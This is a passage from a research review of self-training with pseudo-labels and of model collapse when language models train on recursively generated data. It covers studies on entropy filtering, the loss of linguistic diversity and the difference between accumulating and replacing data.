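| ARC | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 |

Without the filter, the extra answers did not improve results on MMLU and slightly worsened them on MMLU-Pro. With the filter, they helped slightly on all three benchmarks. The gains were somewhat larger for GPT-4o-mini, which went from 77.8% to 79.9% on MMLU. On a set of financial calculations, labelled data alone raised the Llama model's score from 51.1% to 81.3%, and SemiEvol added only 1.1 points more.

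Other studies use MMLU to check what a model has retained, but Luo and colleagues trained and tested on separate MMLU questions, so these scores do not measure retention. They ran no tests of unrelated abilities. They found that SemiEvol lowered the entropy of the model's answers and count this as an improvement in confidence, which it may well be for exam questions. But training on a model's most probable answers would lower entropy whether or not those answers were right.

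Recent work mostly tries to find better filters for pseudo-labels. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, combined an entropy threshold with a small model that checks reasoning, and found that they needed both. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlock the Power of Unlabeled Data in Language Driving Model*, trained a model to answer questions about road scenes. Their system asks each question twice, the second time with hints about nearby objects, and treats an answer as more reliable if it stays the same. With labels for 5% of the data, the model scored 44.85 on a combined measure. Two rounds of self-training on the remaining images raised this to 54.27, compared with 60.68 for a model trained with all the labels.

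Much of the gain seems to have come from learning the wording of the reference answers. The share of single words that matched those answers rose from 17% to 67%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 63% to 69%. The model's score for picking out the important objects fell slightly.

Accurate pseudo-labels aren't always enough either. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, sampled several worked solutions to each unlabelled mathematics problem and measured how far the final answers disagreed:

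H = −(1/log K) Σ p log p

Here K is the number of solutions, and each p is the share of them that reach a given answer. If all five solutions agree, H is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.31, and if all five differ, it is 1. Keeping only problems with low H gave pseudo-answers that were 91% to 100% correct on four benchmarks. He and colleagues then put the solutions into prompts as examples. Accuracy rose by two points on one benchmark and one point on another, and could not rise on a third, where it was already 100%. It fell on the fourth, although 97% of the pseudo-answers there were correct, perhaps because a correct solution to one problem is a poor guide to another.

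This method can't cause forgetting because it never changes the weights. None of the studies that trained on pseudo-labels reports testing retention, so the case for using self-training to protect old abilities has to come from research into on-policy data and self-distillation.

### Training on generations of model output

Repeating the process carries a further risk. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, and trained each new model on text from the one before, continuing for nine further generations. They found that rare content disappeared and that the damage was irreversible, an effect they call model collapse. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reports that the last model responded to a prompt about church architecture by repeating a phrase about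 jackrabbits.

Sampling alone can remove rare wordings from synthetic data. If each generated text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular wording, the chance that a sample of 1,000 texts doesn't contain it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Nothing in such a sample would train a student model to keep the wording, so it is even less likely to appear in the data that student generates for the next one. Common wordings survive, so average quality can look fine for a while. According to Gizmodo, Shumailov described an early stage in which models lose variance and get worse on minority data, and a late stage in which they break down completely.

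Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured the narrowing directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on human text for three tasks, used it to generate a new training set of the same size, trained a fresh copy of OPT on that set, and continued for six generations. The table shows the share of distinct three-word phrases in fixed-length samples and a measure of how much sentence structure varied.

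| Task | Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct phrases | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct phrases | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Stories | Distinct phrases | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |

For stories and abstracts, the largest drop in distinct phrases came in the first generation, when the model had been trained only on human text. Training on synthetic data then caused further drops.

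Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks narrow fastest. Their results support this for sentence structure, but the variety of phrases fell more between the first and last generations for news and abstracts than for stories. This may be because they sampled at a temperature of 0.3 for news, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories, which left the news summaries the least room to vary. In the example with wordings A to D, if each generation samples at a temperature of 0.5 and the next copies the resulting probabilities exactly, A rises from 40% to 91% in three generations and D falls from 10% to about 0.001%.

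Semantic diversity hardly changed in any of the tasks Guo's group tested, whereas Olmo 3 lost most of its semantic diversity in fine-tuning. But the Olmo figures compare answers to the same prompt, while Guo's group compared answers to different prompts, and those answers stay different in meaning because the prompts are different.

The researchers suggest that catastrophic forgetting may have contributed to the narrowing. It could have done so within each generation, but it can't have built up in the weights from one generation to the next, because every generation started from a new copy of the pretrained model. The narrowing must have carried over through the training text.

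In the story task, removing the 20% of texts that a grammar model rated worst made the decline much faster. This is a concern for self-training, which relies on filters. Suppose ten sampled answers contain four of wording A, three of B, two of C and one of D, and the developer keeps the five most probable. Four copies of A and one of B remain, and the entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.72 in one round. This may do little harm if the task has one right answer, as in most of SemiEvol's tests, but for stories or advice it removes much of the variety the developer wanted.

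The other change was to add fresh human stories, a tenth of the original set in each generation, and it helped only a little.

### Adding to real data or replacing it

In these experiments, synthetic text replaced all or most of the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers more often keep their old data and add to it. The researchers trained a sequence of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. In one version, each model after the first trained only on stories generated by its predecessor. In the other, each trained on the original stories and those generated by all earlier models.

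For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on unseen original stories was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, it had risen to 2.39 when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but had fallen to 1.74 when the data accumulated. The accumulated set was four times as large, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with a synthetic set of that size. The loss still rose, to 2.18. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gave a loss of 5.82 with replacement and 1.75 with accumulation.

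A simple model explains the difference. Each generation fits a straight-line relation to data that the previous fit produced, with fresh random noise. If new data replace the old, each generation's noise adds fully to the error, which grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the batch added in generation k makes up only 1/k of the total. Its noise moves the fit by 1/k as much and adds 1/k² to the squared error:

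error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6

where c is the error of a model trained only on the original data and n is the number of generations.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation therefore keeps the error within a limit, but in this model it never improves on the original data. The language models did improve slightly, but later generations also trained for more steps. Outputs can also become somewhat less varied while the average loss stays stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated faces, the generated faces still varied in major ways but lost details such as glasses.

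Later theory supports both sides, partly because researchers define collapse differently. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that keeping any fixed share of real data in each generation limits how far a model can drift from the true distribution. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can hold because a model can stay within that limit and still stop improving. The limit may be too loose to be useful when the share of real data is small. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports, as Guo's group found, that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough in practice, and it leaves open how much a developer needs.

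*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that collapse can also occur in repeated fine-tuning. But the risk is much lower for a developer who pseudo-labels once and keeps the original pairs than it was for Shumailov's later generations of models. In the earlier example, a third of the filtered training set is still original data. SemiEvol also kept its labelled questions through four rounds, and accuracy on the new task kept rising, although accuracy alone would not reveal a loss of variety.
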